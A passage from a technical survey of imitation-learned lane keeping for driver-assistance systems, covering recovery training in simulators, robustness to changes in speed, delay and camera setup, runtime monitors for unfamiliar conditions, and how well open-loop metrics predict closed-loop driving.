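A third, more worrying possibility is that a controller could correct too weakly and still seem to recover because the simulator moves the view back. The world model also receives the later second, so its images tend to converge on the human driver's position too.

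Part of the shortfall may be measurement error. The estimating network misplaces lane lines by 16 cm on average. Random errors cancel over 1,500 drives, but a network trained by regression tends to underestimate large deviations, for the same reason given earlier for weak gains.

Version 0.11 uses classifier-free guidance, which strengthens an input's influence by comparing the network's output with and without that input. The *openpilot 0.11* notes show commanded deviations of one metre and report that the images follow them significantly better with guidance. For safety assurance, this comparison should cover the whole 0.85 m on either side and be made separately for darkness, rain and worn markings, because an average can hide conditions in which the images barely move.

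### Simulating without images

NVIDIA tried a world model that need not generate images. Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, compress each scene into 512 numbers, and their world model predicts how these numbers change after each steering and speed command. During training, the controller acts in these predicted scenes, and an error term penalises any difference between them and the scenes in the human recording. A command that leads away from the human's situation raises the error at later steps, and training adjusts the command.

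In one CARLA town, this controller finished 80% of its routes without a crash, compared with 30% for a behaviour-cloned controller with the same network design. The cloned controller was also trained without the random variation used for the first, but adding it helped only slightly. The researchers also report that, in their experience, ten times as much data does not fix the drift.

They then overrode the steering with a 30-degree command for 0.3 seconds at a time. In the example they show, the cloned controller hit the guardrail after the second disturbance, while the other controller completed the route. In a more realistic simulator, a version trained on 450 hours of real driving also coped with an added control delay of about 250 milliseconds. The researchers give no figures for that test.

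Each training sequence lasts only 1.2 seconds. In that time, the constant steering error from the earlier example moves the car about 6 cm. The controller should therefore learn to recover from sudden disturbances better than to resist slow drift. The tests used sudden disturbances.

### Retraining openpilot in reconstructed scenes

In *Lao Siji* (2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues at Southeast University in China started with openpilot, kept its image-processing network fixed and retrained about 5% of the weights. They used NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, which rebuilds recorded scenes and renders them from wherever the car goes.

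They ran five DAgger-style rounds, with a program as the expert. The program uses a map and aims for the centre of the route, shifted by up to half a metre to match the human driver's position. It calculates a smooth return to that line, in 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, from wherever the controller has put the car. It picks the shortest time that keeps the sideways acceleration within 4 m/s², and gives no label if none does. These times are close to the two to three seconds that Pomerleau used.

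On 433 test scenes, the average score rose from 0.377 for the original openpilot to 0.907. Much of this increase is unrelated to recovery. openpilot has no route input and cannot turn at junctions, so the team added a route input and first trained on human recordings. These steps alone raised the score to 0.766. The five rounds added the remaining 0.142, most of it in the first two.

The causes of failure show more clearly what the rounds taught:

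| | Left the road or route | Hit something in front |
|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot | 132 scenes | 38 scenes |
| After training on human recordings | 56 | 15 |
| After the five rounds | 16 | 15 |

The rounds cut steering failures by more than two-thirds and left front collisions unchanged. That fits the design, since no label included a command to slow down. Braking depended on openpilot's existing estimate of the vehicle ahead and a hand-written rule. Without that rule, front collisions rose to 76.

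The researchers also removed parts of the training data. Removing the labelled recoveries from the controller's own drives lowered the score by 0.117. Removing the images from artificially shifted and rotated positions lowered it by 0.063, even though all the controller's own drives remained, so the two kinds of recovery example seem to complement each other. The researchers suggest this is because the shifted positions surround every recorded image, while the controller's drives cover only the places it happened to reach, but they did not test this explanation. Longer training on human recordings gave the lowest open-loop error among comparable versions, but also the largest increase in failures that were the car's own fault.

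The scoring is lenient for lane keeping, because a scene counts as a steering failure only if the car leaves the road or strays at least 4 m from its route. The example car would touch the lane line after drifting 0.85 m and could move entirely into the next lane without failing. The researchers also chose their settings on the same 433 scenes. However, the score also rose from 0.182 to 0.460 in HUGSIM, a simulator they did not use for training or choosing settings, so the improvement is not confined to AlpaSim.

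Gao and colleagues describe two related methods that differ mainly in the expert the controller learns from. RoaD, from 2025, steers the controller's simulated drives towards the recorded human path and uses them as new demonstrations. OPTED, from 2026, takes its labels from a teacher that learned by trial and error. Both methods also teach speed, which the openpilot retraining did not.

### Traffic, range and shared errors

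On a real road, a lorry driver may brake or sound the horn when a car drifts towards the lorry. Simulators built from recordings reproduce such reactions badly. In simulators that warp recorded images, the surroundings do not react at all. In AlpaSim, as Gao and colleagues used it, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so a simulated car that stops correctly but sets off later than the human driver did can be hit from behind.

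A world model does generate other vehicles' reactions, but it has few recordings of cars drifting towards lorries to learn them from. The later second of the recording that the model is given distorts these reactions further. In one of Goff and colleagues' examples, a traffic light turns green in the simulated images because the recording shows the human driving on. In the same way, this footage could make a neighbouring car give way whenever the recording shows free road a few seconds later. The controller would then learn that its mistakes have milder consequences than they do. This matters less for a system that stays near the lane centre than for one that changes lanes, and it matters most when the car is close to the line.

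Warped images are usable up to about 4 m from the recorded path, which is ample for lane keeping. But comma.ai's simulated drives last at most seven seconds, and a car drifting at 5 cm/s moves only 35 cm in that time. Training can still teach the correction, because every position along the drift has a label. However, a drift that takes 18 seconds to reach the line will not show up as a failure in a seven-second simulation, so the tests have to run longer than the training drives.

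The hardest errors to find are those that the simulator and controller share. In version 0.11, the world model provides both the images and the labels. If it draws clean lane lines on a wet night where a real camera would record glare, the controller is never trained to recover in glare. If its planner returns too slowly from large offsets, the controller will too, and a test that compares the two will not reveal the error. The *openpilot 0.11* notes argue that a controller will not exploit a simulator's flaws if it is the smaller network. This is a hypothesis, and there is reason to doubt it, because a sideways shift takes only a few bits to encode and even a small network could learn to use a cue if the generated images contain one.

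MetaDrive is a useful check because training uses neither its images nor its planner. The three-camera measurement from the previous section is another, and it uses no simulated images. Engineers could repeat it for every new version and compare the gain on real images with the gain on world-model images of the same positions.

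## Roads, weather, speeds and cars unlike the training data

A controller that has learned to recover from its own mistakes can still fail when its surroundings change. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA saw this when they demonstrated their car on a closed course at the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. They set up just before Christmas, during unusually rainy weather, and tuned the network with recordings from the course. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the fences and banners around the course changed as the opening approached. The team recorded more driving with the new light and objects and retrained the network on site. The car then drove well, carrying hundreds of passengers during the show.

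The lanes stayed in the same place when the sun and the banners changed. The network had probably learned to steer partly by objects at the edge of the course, which on a small fixed course indicate the car's position about as well as the lane does. Retraining made the demonstration work, but it isn't practical to retrain a car on a public road each time a billboard changes.

### Six kinds of change

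| What changes | Example | Does one camera image show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Low sun, snow, patched asphalt, new roadside objects | Yes |
| Road layout | Roadworks that shift a lane | Usually |
| Traffic | A car passing close by | Yes |
| Speed | Driving at 15 m/s when every recording was at 30 m/s | Hardly |
| Steering delay | A slower computer or a slacker steering system | No |
| Camera or vehicle | A camera turned by one degree, a longer wheelbase | Partly |

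The last column matters because most of the software that watches for unfamiliar conditions works from camera images.

### Light, layout and traffic

Some of NVIDIA's engineers had seen a cruder version of the sunlight problem in DAVE, a 50 cm robot car they built for a US defence research project. DAVE tended to drive towards the sun when it was low and in view.

More varied recordings help. In *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance*, Innocenti, Lindén and colleagues (2017) trained a network of roughly NVIDIA's 2016 design on about 1.4 million images, without adding altered copies. The images came from Volvo's recordings of five years of test trips across Europe, in many kinds of light and weather. The network steered well in two simulators with computer-drawn graphics and recovered after the researchers deliberately misaligned the car. The simulated roads looked very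 different from the recorded ones, but drawn roads tend to be cleaner than real ones, so this change may be easier to handle than the change from rain to sun.

Changes in road layout seem harder. *WZPlanner* (2026) tests a network that finds lanes and roadworks. Its F1 score for lanes, which penalizes both missed and false lanes, was 0.97 in towns from its training data and 0.50 in unfamiliar towns. In the unfamiliar towns, the network found only about half of the lanes, but it placed those it found within 20 cm on average, compared with 8 cm in familiar towns. Measuring only the average position error of detected lanes would therefore have missed most of the problem.

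A training run for ALVINN lasted about four minutes and contained few passing cars, if any, and the steering could become erratic when one appeared in a test. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, modelled what such rare events look like and added them to the training images. The correct steering is the same whether or not a car is passing, so these images teach the network to ignore the car. A network trained on two miles of motorway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 mph. However, the method covers only disturbances that an engineer has thought of.

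Researchers have misled lane keeping networks by deliberately altering the road surface, so a manufacturer cannot assume that weather or wear caused every unfamiliar image.

### Faster or slower than the recordings

Steering takes time to have an effect, so a driver starts steering before the bend, at a distance of speed × delay. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the driver of the example car has to start steering 9 m before the bend at 30 m/s, but only 4.5 m before it at 15 m/s. Between those two points, the correct steering for the same image depends on speed.

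Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested how steering networks handle speeds absent from their training data, using a one-tenth-scale car on a 17 m indoor track. They recorded slow laps of about 24 seconds and fast laps of about 15 seconds. A previously trained network drove both sets so that a person's clumsiness at high speed would not distort the comparison. They then trained new networks on either the slow or the fast laps and had each network drive ten laps at each speed.

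| Training data | Network input | Collisions, slow laps | Collisions, fast laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow driving | One image | 0 | 10 |
| Fast driving | One image | 16 | 2 |
| Slow driving | Three images | 0 | 20 |
| Fast driving | Three images | 19 | 8 |

Networks trained on slow driving turned too late at high speed and hit the outside wall, while those trained on fast driving turned too early at low speed and hit the inside wall. Open-loop tests showed only part of this problem. The average error of the single-image network trained on slow driving doubled, from 0.0232 on slow recordings to 0.0473 on fast ones. The error of the single-image network trained on fast driving rose only from 0.0237 on fast recordings to 0.0266 on slow ones, although its collisions rose from 2 to 16.

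Engineers often test a new network at low speed first because that is safer. On this evidence, they may reject a good controller that way, and a pass at low speed is weak evidence of how the network will perform on a motorway. The numbers will not carry over to motorways, because motorway bends are far gentler than those on the track and each row of results comes from only one network. Tampuu and colleagues expect a change in speed to affect networks that output a path less, because people drive much the same path at different speeds.

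### Delay

In the two-equation model, the example controller (k = 0.001, d = 0.063) can tolerate a delay if the car travels less than about 20 m during it. That limits the delay to 1.4 seconds at 15 m/s, 0.7 seconds at 30 m/s and 0.5 seconds at 40 m/s.

Real networks can be much less tolerant of delay. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested several versions of a driving network with added delay. With up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. With 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8%, and collision rates were at least 83%. Performance fell sharply at around 150 milliseconds, so a network that drives well with a 100-millisecond delay can tolerate less additional delay than its score suggests.

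Tampuu and colleagues tried to compensate for computing time by pairing each image with the steering that a skilled driver applied a little later. The driver took 8.3 seconds per lap of their track. The table gives the fastest laps, in seconds, that each network could drive safely.

| Computing delay | Steering from the same moment | 50 ms later | 150 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 8.5 | 7.4 | Could not drive |
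| 74 ms | 10.1 | 9.1 | Could not drive |
| 124 ms | 12.5 | 11.3 | 9.1 |

A shift of 150 milliseconds made up for most of the longest delay, but the same network could not complete a clean lap at shorter delays. A faster computer could therefore make a compensated controller fail. Each added delay also meant fewer commands per second, so the experiment does not separate the effects of delay and command rate. Varying the delay in training, as comma.ai does, should make a network less sensitive to it, at least within the range of delays used in training.

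### Another camera, another car

To the network, a camera turned by one degree looks like a heading error of one degree that never goes away. The example controller steers against it until the offset term cancels it:

offset = d × angle / k = 0.063 × 0.01745 / 0.001 = 1.1 m

A large enough error in the camera's assumed angle would make the car settle beyond the lane line, even though the network is working as trained. To keep the car's position error below 10 cm, the system has to know the camera's angle to within a tenth of a degree.

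Differences between cars are a milder problem. A curvature command suits any car, but the software needs the right wheelbase to convert it to a wheel angle. If the software assumes a wheelbase of 2.7 m and the car's is 3.0 m, a command of 0.001 per metre produces a curvature of 0.0009 per metre. In a bend with a 1,000 m radius, this gives the same constant error of 0.0001 per metre as earlier, and the car settles 10 cm off centre.

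### Detecting unfamiliar images by rebuilding them

A monitor is software that runs beside the controller and raises an alarm when conditions look unfamiliar or the output looks doubtful. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau built one into ALVINN by giving the network a second set of outputs that had to reproduce the 30 by 32 pixel input image. The network had too few internal units to store every pixel, so it learned to encode features that recurred in training, such as road edges, and its reconstructions of unusual scenes were garbled.

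Pomerleau measured the error in a network's reconstruction of its input image as one minus the correlation between the two images. On a quarter-mile stretch where a one-lane path became a two-lane street, this reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error. ALVINN slowed down when the reconstruction error was high, and it could choose between networks trained for different roads by using the one with the lowest reconstruction error.

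SelfOracle, described by Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, moves the rebuilding into a separate network:

1. An autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it, trains on images of normal driving.
2. Software calculates the mean squared pixel difference between each training image and its copy.
3. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these differences and sets a threshold that only a chosen share of normal images should exceed.
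4. On the road, it averages the differences over the last few images, so that one odd frame does not set off an alarm.
5. It raises an alarm when the average passes the threshold.

The test covered 72 simulated drives at up to 30 mph, most of them with intermittent darkness, rain, snow or fog. A warning counted only if it came at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the best version of the monitor caught 77% of failures and gave false alarms in 4.6% of the three-second windows of normal driving, or about one a minute. The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% for the 77% result, which its results do not support. With the threshold set for 1%, false alarms fell to 0.2% of windows, or about one every 25 minutes, but the monitor caught only 56% of failures.

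### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. Their steering commands are similar where the recordings determine the answer and tend to scatter elsewhere, so the spread can serve as an alarm signal. A variant that needs less computation runs one network several times and switches off a few random units on each pass, a technique called dropout.

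*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both with SelfOracle on 265 failures in the same simulator. The networks had NVIDIA's 2016 design.

| Monitor | Failures caught 1 s ahead | Failures caught 3 s ahead | Alarms that were right, 3 s ahead | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 88% | 77% | Under 5 ms |
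| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 84% | 89% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 83% | 34% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 53% | 12.8 ms |

The ensembles clearly did best, and ten small networks are practical to run. But Grewal and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold by its score on these same failures, which makes all of the monitors look better than they would on new ones. The warning times also apply to a car at 30 mph, which covers 40 m in three seconds. If the warning comes when an unfamiliar stretch of road enters the camera's view, the example car would reach that stretch in 1.3 seconds rather than three.

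### Predicting the error

A network can also learn to output its own uncertainty. For each image it gives a curvature and a standard deviation s, and training minimises

log s + (error²) / (2s²)

A small s increases the penalty for every error and a large s adds a penalty of its own, so the best s matches the typical size of the error. At the motorway exit described earlier, where half the drivers leave, all the members of an ensemble would learn the same useless average of −0.001 per metre, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Predicted uncertainty would reveal it, with s = 0.001. On an unfamiliar image, though, s is itself an extrapolation and may come out small, so the ensemble is the better guide there.

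A related method trains a separate monitor to predict how badly a planner will perform. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts false alarms per minute of driving, which is how a driver would experience them. Across four planners, the monitor caught 34% to 54% of collision episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds. The test was demanding because the planners proposed a collision every 26 to 45 seconds, but no driver would tolerate either false alarm rate.

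*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) found that, for two driving networks, monitors without access to the network's internal values predicted failures better than monitors that read them. The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random failure higher than a random success (0.5 is guessing). For a planning network, a monitor that read the internal values reached 0.868, while one given only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. For a network that maps lanes, the figures were 0.780 and 0.825. This is encouraging for outside testers, who often have only the inputs and outputs.

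### Fewer false alarms, later warnings

Waiting for several suspicious images in a row removes many false alarms. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, the monitor in *LSRE* (2025) wrongly flagged 8.29% of images. Filtering its output over time reduced this to 0.98%, which is still about 18 seconds of false alarms.

The wait costs warning time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats the choice as a problem in statistics: detect a change as soon as possible while keeping the average time between false alarms above a set limit. For independent measurements, a classical result by the statistician Gary Lorden gives the shortest achievable delay as roughly

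ln(images between false alarms) / D

where D is the average evidence that one image provides. One false alarm in ten hours, at 30 images a second, is one in 1.08 million images, whose logarithm is 13.9. If D is 0.5, as it might be for sudden heavy snow, the alarm takes 28 images, or just under a second. If D is 0.1, for a subtler change, it takes 4.6 seconds, and a car with a heading error of one degree is out of its lane after 1.6. Consecutive images are not independent, so real delays will be longer.

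Alarm thresholds can also become less accurate as conditions change. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of robot arms, a fixed threshold gave false alarm rates from 8% to 23% on different sets of tasks. Updating the threshold only after successful runs held the rate at 8% to 9%, except when several conditions drifted at once. Updating it after every run, including failures, made the monitor less sensitive to failure, and on one set of tasks it flagged only 29% of failing runs, down from 94%. A car that adjusts its own threshold would therefore need a reliable way to identify which stretches of driving had gone well, and the absence of driver intervention is not a fully reliable sign.

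### Unfamiliar and harmless, familiar and dangerous

Snow on the fields beside a clear motorway makes every image unusual but does not change the correct steering. When SelfOracle was tested in altered conditions, only 405 of its best version's 1,432 alarms came before a failure. Pomerleau's measure tracked steering error so closely partly because ALVINN used the same few internal units to steer and to reconstruct the image. A separate autoencoder shares no units with the controller, so a cloud may raise its reconstruction error as much as a missing lane line does.

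An old lane line left over from roadworks looks just like the lines in the training data, so an autoencoder reconstructs it well, the networks in an ensemble agree on it, and the car follows it out of the lane. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection, the network sometimes labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence. Changes in speed and delay are just as hard to detect, because single images look almost the same. Tampuu and colleagues detected unfamiliar speeds fairly well from the internal values of networks that take three images (AUROC of 0.83 and 0.91), but this method works only if the network receives more than one image.

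Requiring two kinds of evidence reduces false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a monitor that raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the robot's proposed actions are also uncertain. It caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a variant that caught them all. However, it raises no alarm when the network proposes a wrong action with low uncertainty in an unfamiliar place.

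### After the alarm

The simplest response is to slow down. The uncertainty monitor tested in *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes at 2.5 m/s² along the planned path and goes on to a full stop if the request persists for ten updates. From 30 m/s, that takes 12 seconds and 180 m, and all the while the network that caused the alarm is still steering. If it has the constant error of 0.0001 per metre and does not correct its position, the offset depends only on distance:

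½ × 0.0001 × 180² = 1.6 m

The car would stop well over the line. Slowing gives a driver more time to react and makes a crash less severe, but it does not reduce how far the car drifts over a given distance. Slowing may also take the controller below the speeds in its training data, and the minicars trained at high speed hit the inside wall when they drove slower than in training.

A lane centring system can instead hand over to the driver, who is responsible throughout but may not take over in time. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a driver. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes faults after which the car can keep driving with reduced capability from those after which it only has to reach a safe stop. In both cases something must still steer the car, and a fallback that relies on the same camera and training data as the controller may fail along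 with it.

### Refusing to engage

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. Software can enforce it by checking those conditions before the system engages and while it drives. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* describes research that uses such checks to reduce what the car does as it approaches a limit, before its driving becomes unsafe.

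Many of the checks need no neural network, including those for the changes that are hardest to see in camera images. A map gives the type of road, the wipers or a rain sensor give some idea of the weather, and the car measures its own speed. Software can time its own computation and compare the curvature it commanded with how the car turned, which would reveal an unusual delay or the wrong wheelbase.

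The weakness of rules that limit when a system may drive is that someone has to list the conditions in advance. For example, rules about road type, rain and speed would have allowed NVIDIA's car to set off in Las Vegas after the banners changed.

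## Measuring whether the system stays in its lane

A car can drift over the line even on a permitted road, in permitted weather and at a permitted speed. A safety argument requires an estimate of how often this happens, and measuring it takes a lot of driving. Engineers therefore often use the open-loop error instead, which they can calculate from existing recordings.

### Low error and bad driving

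In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator. They measured each network's squared steering error on recordings, then had it drive 25 routes in an unfamiliar town. Among the half with the lowest error, the correlation between error and the share of routes completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two of the networks had the same error in that town, 0.0066, yet one completed 4% of its routes and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network drove well and the other crashed every time, usually because it mistimed a turn, which hardly changes an average over hours of video.

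An average also doesn't show whether errors accumulate. Suppose one network always commands 0.0001 per metre too much curvature to the left, and another makes an error of the same size but randomly to the left or right in each image. Their squared errors are identical, but if neither corrects its position, after 4.3 seconds the constant error has moved the example car 0.85 m and the random one typically about 8 cm. Codevilla and colleagues tried summing signed errors over several images, which should reveal the difference, but the correlation did not improve. Most failures in their town may have come from turns rather than slow drift, so summing signed errors could still be useful on motorways.

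Changing the recordings helped more. Adding steering noise to the test drives raised the correlation to 0.54, and adding images from two extra cameras pointing 30 degrees to the sides raised it to 0.77. An open-loop test is therefore more informative when its images show the car out of position and its labels give the steering needed to correct that position.

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested two open-source steering networks in 50 simulated lane-keeping scenarios. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. One network passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop test in 22 scenarios, and the other did so in 17. The reverse never happened. In one scenario the steering error stayed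 below 1 degree throughout, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 m off centre.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, added a third network and used 90 scenarios. When a network passed the open-loop test, it still failed the closed-loop test 75% to 80% of the time. In two of 270 comparisons, a network failed the open-loop test but passed the closed-loop test, both times close to the pass mark and on short roads. The researchers also looked for conditions in which the open-loop test alone would be enough, but their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time.

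The open-loop pass mark was lenient, which explains part of the gap. Even if the 2.5 degrees are measured at the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, they amount to 0.17 degrees at the front wheels. That is 11 times the constant error that takes the example car out of its lane in 4.3 seconds. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the pass mark changed the counts but not the conclusion.

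### Better formulas

Codevilla and colleagues had found that error measures that ignore errors below a threshold did better than squared error, with correlations of about 0.65. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 model variants on longer routes with traffic, where the two threshold measures reached only 0.22 and 0.56. They then gave more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain. This raised the correlation to 0.69 when they estimated uncertainty with dropout and to 0.80 when they used an ensemble. On longer outdoor drives with a radio-controlled car, however, the unweighted error tracked the overall driving score better than the weighted error.

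In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for recent driving networks. For seven methods, they report a statistically insignificant rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and closed-loop driving score. The figures they print give a weaker correlation of about −0.14.

They found a much stronger relation with the closed-loop score, 0.90 across eight methods, for the score from NAVSIM, which checks a single four-second planned path for collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. This is encouraging for driving in general, but less so for lane keeping. Progress was the component that best predicted the closed-loop score (0.83), while avoiding collisions reached only 0.45, partly because the closed-loop benchmark penalises slow driving. The planned path is also short. In four seconds, the constant error from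 earlier moves the example car 72 cm, which is not quite enough to reach the line.

Open-loop error can still help compare closely related networks. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as one family of networks received more data and computing power. Such comparisons need care when the training method changes, since the comma.ai controller that drifted had the lowest open-loop error of the company's three. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats scores like NAVSIM's as proxy evidence and recommends adding at least one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts. For lane keeping, developers can reasonably use open-loop error to reject bad networks early, but a low error does not justify putting a network on the road.

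### What to count as a failure

The most direct measure is the lateral offset over time, but averaging it can hide a brief departure from the lane. Suppose the example car has a root-mean-square offset of 20 cm and once in an hour spends two seconds a full metre off centre. This puts it 15 cm over the line but raises the root-mean-square offset for the hour to only about 20.1 cm. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore recorded the maximum distance from the lane centre in each drive.

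Percentages of time have the same weakness. Innocenti and colleagues found that their simulated car, which had 0.875 m to spare on each side, stayed roughly half a metre from the lane lines 95% of the time. The other 5%, or three minutes an hour, matters most for safety.

The offset alone doesn't show how urgent the situation is. The time to line crossing does, and it is calculated by dividing the remaining margin by the sideways speed. A car 40 cm off centre and parallel to the lane is in no immediate danger, but with a heading error of 1 degree towards the nearer line, the example car would cross it in 0.45 m / 0.52 m/s, or about 0.9 seconds. The lowest time to line crossing in a drive shows near misses that never became failures.

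Contact with the lane boundary is the clearest failure to count. NVIDIA's 2016 simulator intervened when the car was more than a metre from the lane centre, by which point the example car would already be over the line. NVIDIA later changed the rule, and its simulator now records a failure whenever a wheel touches a boundary that human labellers have marked. Bojarski and colleagues rejected distance from the human driver's path as a criterion because it fails on wide roads and wherever the human was off centre.

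The mean distance between failures is the distance driven divided by the number of failures. It depends on what happens after each failure. NVIDIA's simulator puts the car back in the lane centre. In CARLA's original benchmark, the drive continued. Codevilla and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a car that leaves the road and then crashes might therefore count as one failure or two. Their own benchmark ends the drive at the first serious collision.

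In road trials, testers usually count how often the safety driver takes over. That number depends on the driver, because a cautious one takes over earlier, and so more often, than a relaxed one.

Comfort is measured separately from safety, but the two can affect each other. Innocenti and colleagues' network produced almost five times as much discomfort from sudden changes in sideways acceleration as a perfectly centred drive. They smoothed its steering by giving each new command a weight of 0.1 and the running average a weight of 0.9. At 20 images a second, this would add an average delay of 0.45 seconds, and the example controller can tolerate only 0.7 seconds.

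### When 90% means once a minute

For its 2016 system, NVIDIA reported "autonomy". Bojarski and colleagues assumed that each intervention would take a person six seconds to retake control, re-centre the car and restart the system:

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds / total time) × 100%

The paper's example is 10 interventions in 600 seconds, or one a minute, which gives 90%. The table converts other values for a car travelling at 30 m/s.

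| Autonomy | Time per intervention | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 minute | 1.8 km |
| 98% | 5 minutes | 9 km |
| 99.9% | 100 minutes | 180 km |
| 99.99% | 16.7 hours | 1,800 km |

The formula turns a large difference in safety into a small difference in percentage. The result also depends as much on the assumed six seconds per intervention as on the number of interventions. If a person needed only three seconds, the same 10 interventions would give 95%.

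On the road, NVIDIA measured the share of time the system was steering, excluding lane changes and turns. The system steered for about 98% of a typical local drive in New Jersey. If each takeover lasted six seconds, the driver would have taken over about every five minutes.

### From 10 km to 500 km

NVIDIA later switched to measuring the average distance between takeovers. Early versions of PilotNet averaged about 10 km in the centre lane of the Garden State Parkway, a New Jersey motorway. In mid-2020, Bojarski and colleagues reported that the best version averaged about 500 km on motorways, using one camera and no map, radar or laser scanner. At 30 m/s, that is an improvement from one takeover every five or six minutes to one every four and a half hours.

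They left out places where motorways split or merge, which are among the hardest for lane keeping. Their chart of progress over the years also comes from the simulator. The longest road test they describe ran from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain. It covered about 1,300 km, with one intervention on the motorway.

These figures are now dated, and newer ones often use other units. comma.ai's 2025 trial reported the share of distance driven with the system engaged. Academic work increasingly reports results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with difficult traffic. Of the 15 methods that Wang and colleagues list, the best completed 71.4% of those routes without a violation. Neither measure can be converted into a distance between lane departures, so they don't show how much lane keeping has improved since 2020.

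### A map of where recovery fails

Long drives contain few large offsets, so they say little about recovery. A more efficient test starts the car out of position on purpose. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Jordy Kieto proposes such a test:

1. Place the car 1, 2 or 3 m to the left or right of the lane centre, pointing along the lane or 15 or 30 degrees to either side. That gives 30 starting positions.
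2. Let the network drive.
3. Count a recovery if, within five seconds and without a collision, the car comes within 0.5 m and 5 degrees of the lane's centre and direction and stays there for one second.
4. Plot the recovery rate and the time taken for each starting position.

Kieto has not yet run the test. The grid suits a speed of roughly 8 m/s, at which the training data was recorded. At 30 m/s, a car pointing 15 degrees off would cross the example lane's line in about a tenth of a second.

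A motorway version needs smaller steps, and it should count any contact with the line as a failure, even if the car returns. The table gives the largest offset that the two equations of motion predict for the example controller (k = 0.001, d = 0.063) when the car starts at a given offset and points towards the nearer line. These predictions assume no steering delay.

| Starting offset | Parallel | 1 degree | 2 degrees | 3 degrees |
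|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 20 cm | 41 cm | 61 cm |
| 20 cm | 20 cm | 36 cm | 56 cm | 76 cm |
| 40 cm | 40 cm | 53 cm | 72 cm | 92 cm (over the line) |
| 60 cm | 60 cm | 71 cm | 89 cm (over the line) | 108 cm (over the line) |
| 80 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm (over the line) | 107 cm (over the line) | 125 cm (over the line) |

The failures are all in one corner of the table, with a smooth boundary. A learned controller's failures may be less regular. The controller might recover from 60 cm on the left but not on the right, or fail at 40 cm wherever the markings are worn, so engineers would have to repeat the test for different roads, light and speeds. Each position also needs many runs, because even 20 recoveries out of 20 are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%.

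The time limit also needs thought. The example controller reduces an offset to a twentieth of its initial size in about five seconds. With a quarter of the gain and half the damping term, it would take about ten, so a five-second limit might fail a controller that is slow but never touches a line. Recording the time taken as well as the pass or fail result avoids this problem.

Kieto reports seeing the network leave the lane or even the road, steer back and carry on, although its training data contained no recovery drives. The network also drove for hours without a collision. This is weak evidence that networks can generalise to recovery, because nobody counted the failed attempts and there was no other traffic. Every training recording began up to 25 cm and 3 degrees out of position, so the network had small corrections to learn from. It also received a list of points along the lane centre,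 taken from the simulator's map and the car's exact position. A network with only a camera would have to work out its offset from the image.

Innocenti and colleagues' camera-only network also recovered when they misaligned the simulated car, although they knew of no such recoveries in its training recordings. They do not report recovery rates either.

### Searching for difficult roads

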